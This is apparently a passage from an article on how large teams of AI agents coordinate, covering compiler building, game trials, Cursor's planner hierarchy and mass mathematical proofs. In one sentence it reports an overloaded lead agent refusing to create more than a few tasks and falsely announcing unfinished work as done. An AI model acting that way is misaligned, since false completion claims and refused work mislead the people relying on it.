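These locks did not stop all sixteen agents from fixing the same bug when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because compiling the kernel was a single task. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in those files. Different agents could now work on different bugs, and the finished compiler built Linux for three types of processor. Building it took two weeks and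 nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

Work on the kernel therefore stalled because of a fault in the task's design, and discussion would not have split up the work as well as the new test did. The compiler's remaining defects look more like limits of the model's ability. For example, the code it produced for one early stage of starting Linux exceeded 60 kilobytes, when the limit was 32. Claude Opus 4.6 could not solve this problem, and its fixes for other weaknesses often broke features that already worked.

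### Fixed roles

Anthropic tested roles in its game-building trials, which gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

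The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games, with baffling interfaces, a steep learning curve and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which is a limit of ability. Because every game was bad, their quality is weak evidence about which kind of team works best.

The differences between models were much larger. As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents on those two models failed to coordinate, proposing 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and leaving most of them unresolved.

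Anthropic also measured how much agents shared code, using the proportion of each file that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 90% of the only file it worked on would score 0.1. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had low scores, which shows that they merged more than the older models mainly by avoiding joint work. Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with more sharing, although sharing stayed low for all the models, according to Anthropic's description of the chart.

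Roles can make copies behave differently from one another without making the group more successful. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents to guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were not told the size of their group. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low.

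Identical agents tend to overshoot in this game. Suppose the target is 250 and ten agents each guess 30, for a total of 300. If all ten lower their guesses by 10, the total falls to 200, and if all ten then raise them by 10, it returns to 300. They would reach 250 if only five of them changed their guesses, but all ten get the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personal values. In the third, agents received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The personas made agents' patterns of guessing more distinct. One agent, for example, explained its guess by its experience of "corraling cattle". The added instruction made the patterns even more distinct and better matched to the group's goal.

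Yet the overall success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis suggested that the extra instruction helped indirectly by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but this estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The instruction may also have drawbacks, as Alibaba's Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning loops while trying to reconcile its own search strategy with the group's feedback. The game is difficult mostly because the agents are not told the size of the group or the others' guesses, which would make it easy.

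*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues against assigning fixed roles, because a language model, unlike a person, can switch from architect to analyst without retraining, so a fixed role only limits it. In the paper's tests, however, agents with almost complete freedom did worst, scoring 0.503 for quality. The best arrangement, which scored 0.724 in a pilot, had agents act in sequence and choose their own roles within limits. Acting in sequence also removes the symmetry between copies, since the second agent can respond to what the first has done. Fixed roles may be most useful where agents must act at the same time.

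### Planners that assign the work

A central planner reduces the number of conversations a team needs. Five equal agents form ten pairs, each of which may need to coordinate, while one planner and four workers have only four links. For 1,000 agents, the figures are 499,500 and 999. Mieczkowski and colleagues add that a planner can keep work consistent by letting only one agent at a time update anything shared. Assigning tasks beforehand worked well in their experiments, but the researchers knew all twenty tasks in advance, unlike a planner on a real project.

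Cursor went through several versions before it found one that worked. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes them in order:

1. A planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent handed out tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the earlier problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change when new issues came up.
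2. One lead agent did all the planning and supervising continuously. It had so many duties that it began to stop working at random, refuse to create more than a few tasks, and announce that the job was finished when it was not.
3. A main planner divided the project and created further planners for the larger parts. Workers carried out single tasks on their own copies of the code and then reported to the planner that had requested them.

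In the final version of Cursor's system, workers do not communicate with one another. Each report includes concerns and unexpected findings as well as the completed work, so information reaches the planner that needs it without going to everyone. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and combined all the code, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

The system ran for about a week without human help and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works". Cursor had never intended it for outside use. The comparison with equal peers is informal, because the company changed the models and prompts as well as the structure of the team.

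Lin blames some of the browser's faults on the instructions. The agents were told to implement web standards and spent time on rarely used features. They also gave too little attention to speed until the instructions included it. A planner passes on a badly specified goal as efficiently as a good one, so these faults came from the design of the task.

When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole team, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The team worked faster when a small, steady rate of errors was allowed, provided that an agent regularly cleaned up a copy for release. A team with a common goal can do best when most members ignore a visible problem and trust someone else to fix it.

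### A shared record of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of Claude agents in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. These attempts still contributed about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof, so the agents could do much of the mathematics.

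The project recovered after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see which ones are ready to prove. It also describes each result in ordinary language. According to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, this lets contributors find and reuse results instead of proving them again. Unlike the stream of messages, the graph gave agents an up-to-date account of the project that they could consult without remembering the conversation.

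Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a much larger team reproduced the proof two months later without Prove2Me. One lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens. Their proof was one-seventh as long. The prompt told the lead to divide the problem and the helpers to expect work from it. All the agents could use a general-purpose database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work.

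Besides its structure, the larger team had the advantage of a newer model, and it started with 47 proved results from the earlier project and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Its success shows that 1,000 copies can work together under a single lead, but it doesn't show that they did better than equal peers would have with the same database.

Anthropic had also found that about 100 agents were the most a single computer could support. More than half the runs of that size had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The computer's limits caused these failures, but someone who looked only at the results might have concluded that 100 agents cannot coordinate. Martin's team gave each agent its own virtual machine.

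### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest team to have published an account of its work solved a famous problem about fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smoothly moving fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing a computer-checked version took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

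The agents could send messages only within their own group. People at OpenAI told some groups to look for a proof that fluids always move smoothly and others to look for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Leaving 10,000 similar agents to choose their own direction would have risked them all choosing the same one.

People also decided when to change course. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to succeed.

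The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes, or one message for about every 48,000 tokens, so they did a great deal of separate work for each message. OpenAI does not compare the team with independent agents given the same resources, so its account leaves open how much the messages contributed. The account does show that copies of one model can differ enough to be useful in such numbers, at least when people give them different starting points.

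Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, report a smaller but more direct comparison that used one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, throughout. They tested it on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A system that first explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer solved 18 (78%).

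Teams that talk from the start tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. The phased system addresses this by keeping agents apart while they look for ideas, which preserves some variety, and then bringing them together to check each idea properly. OpenAI's separate groups similarly exchanged ideas only after some time.

In another set of tests, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as several separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.
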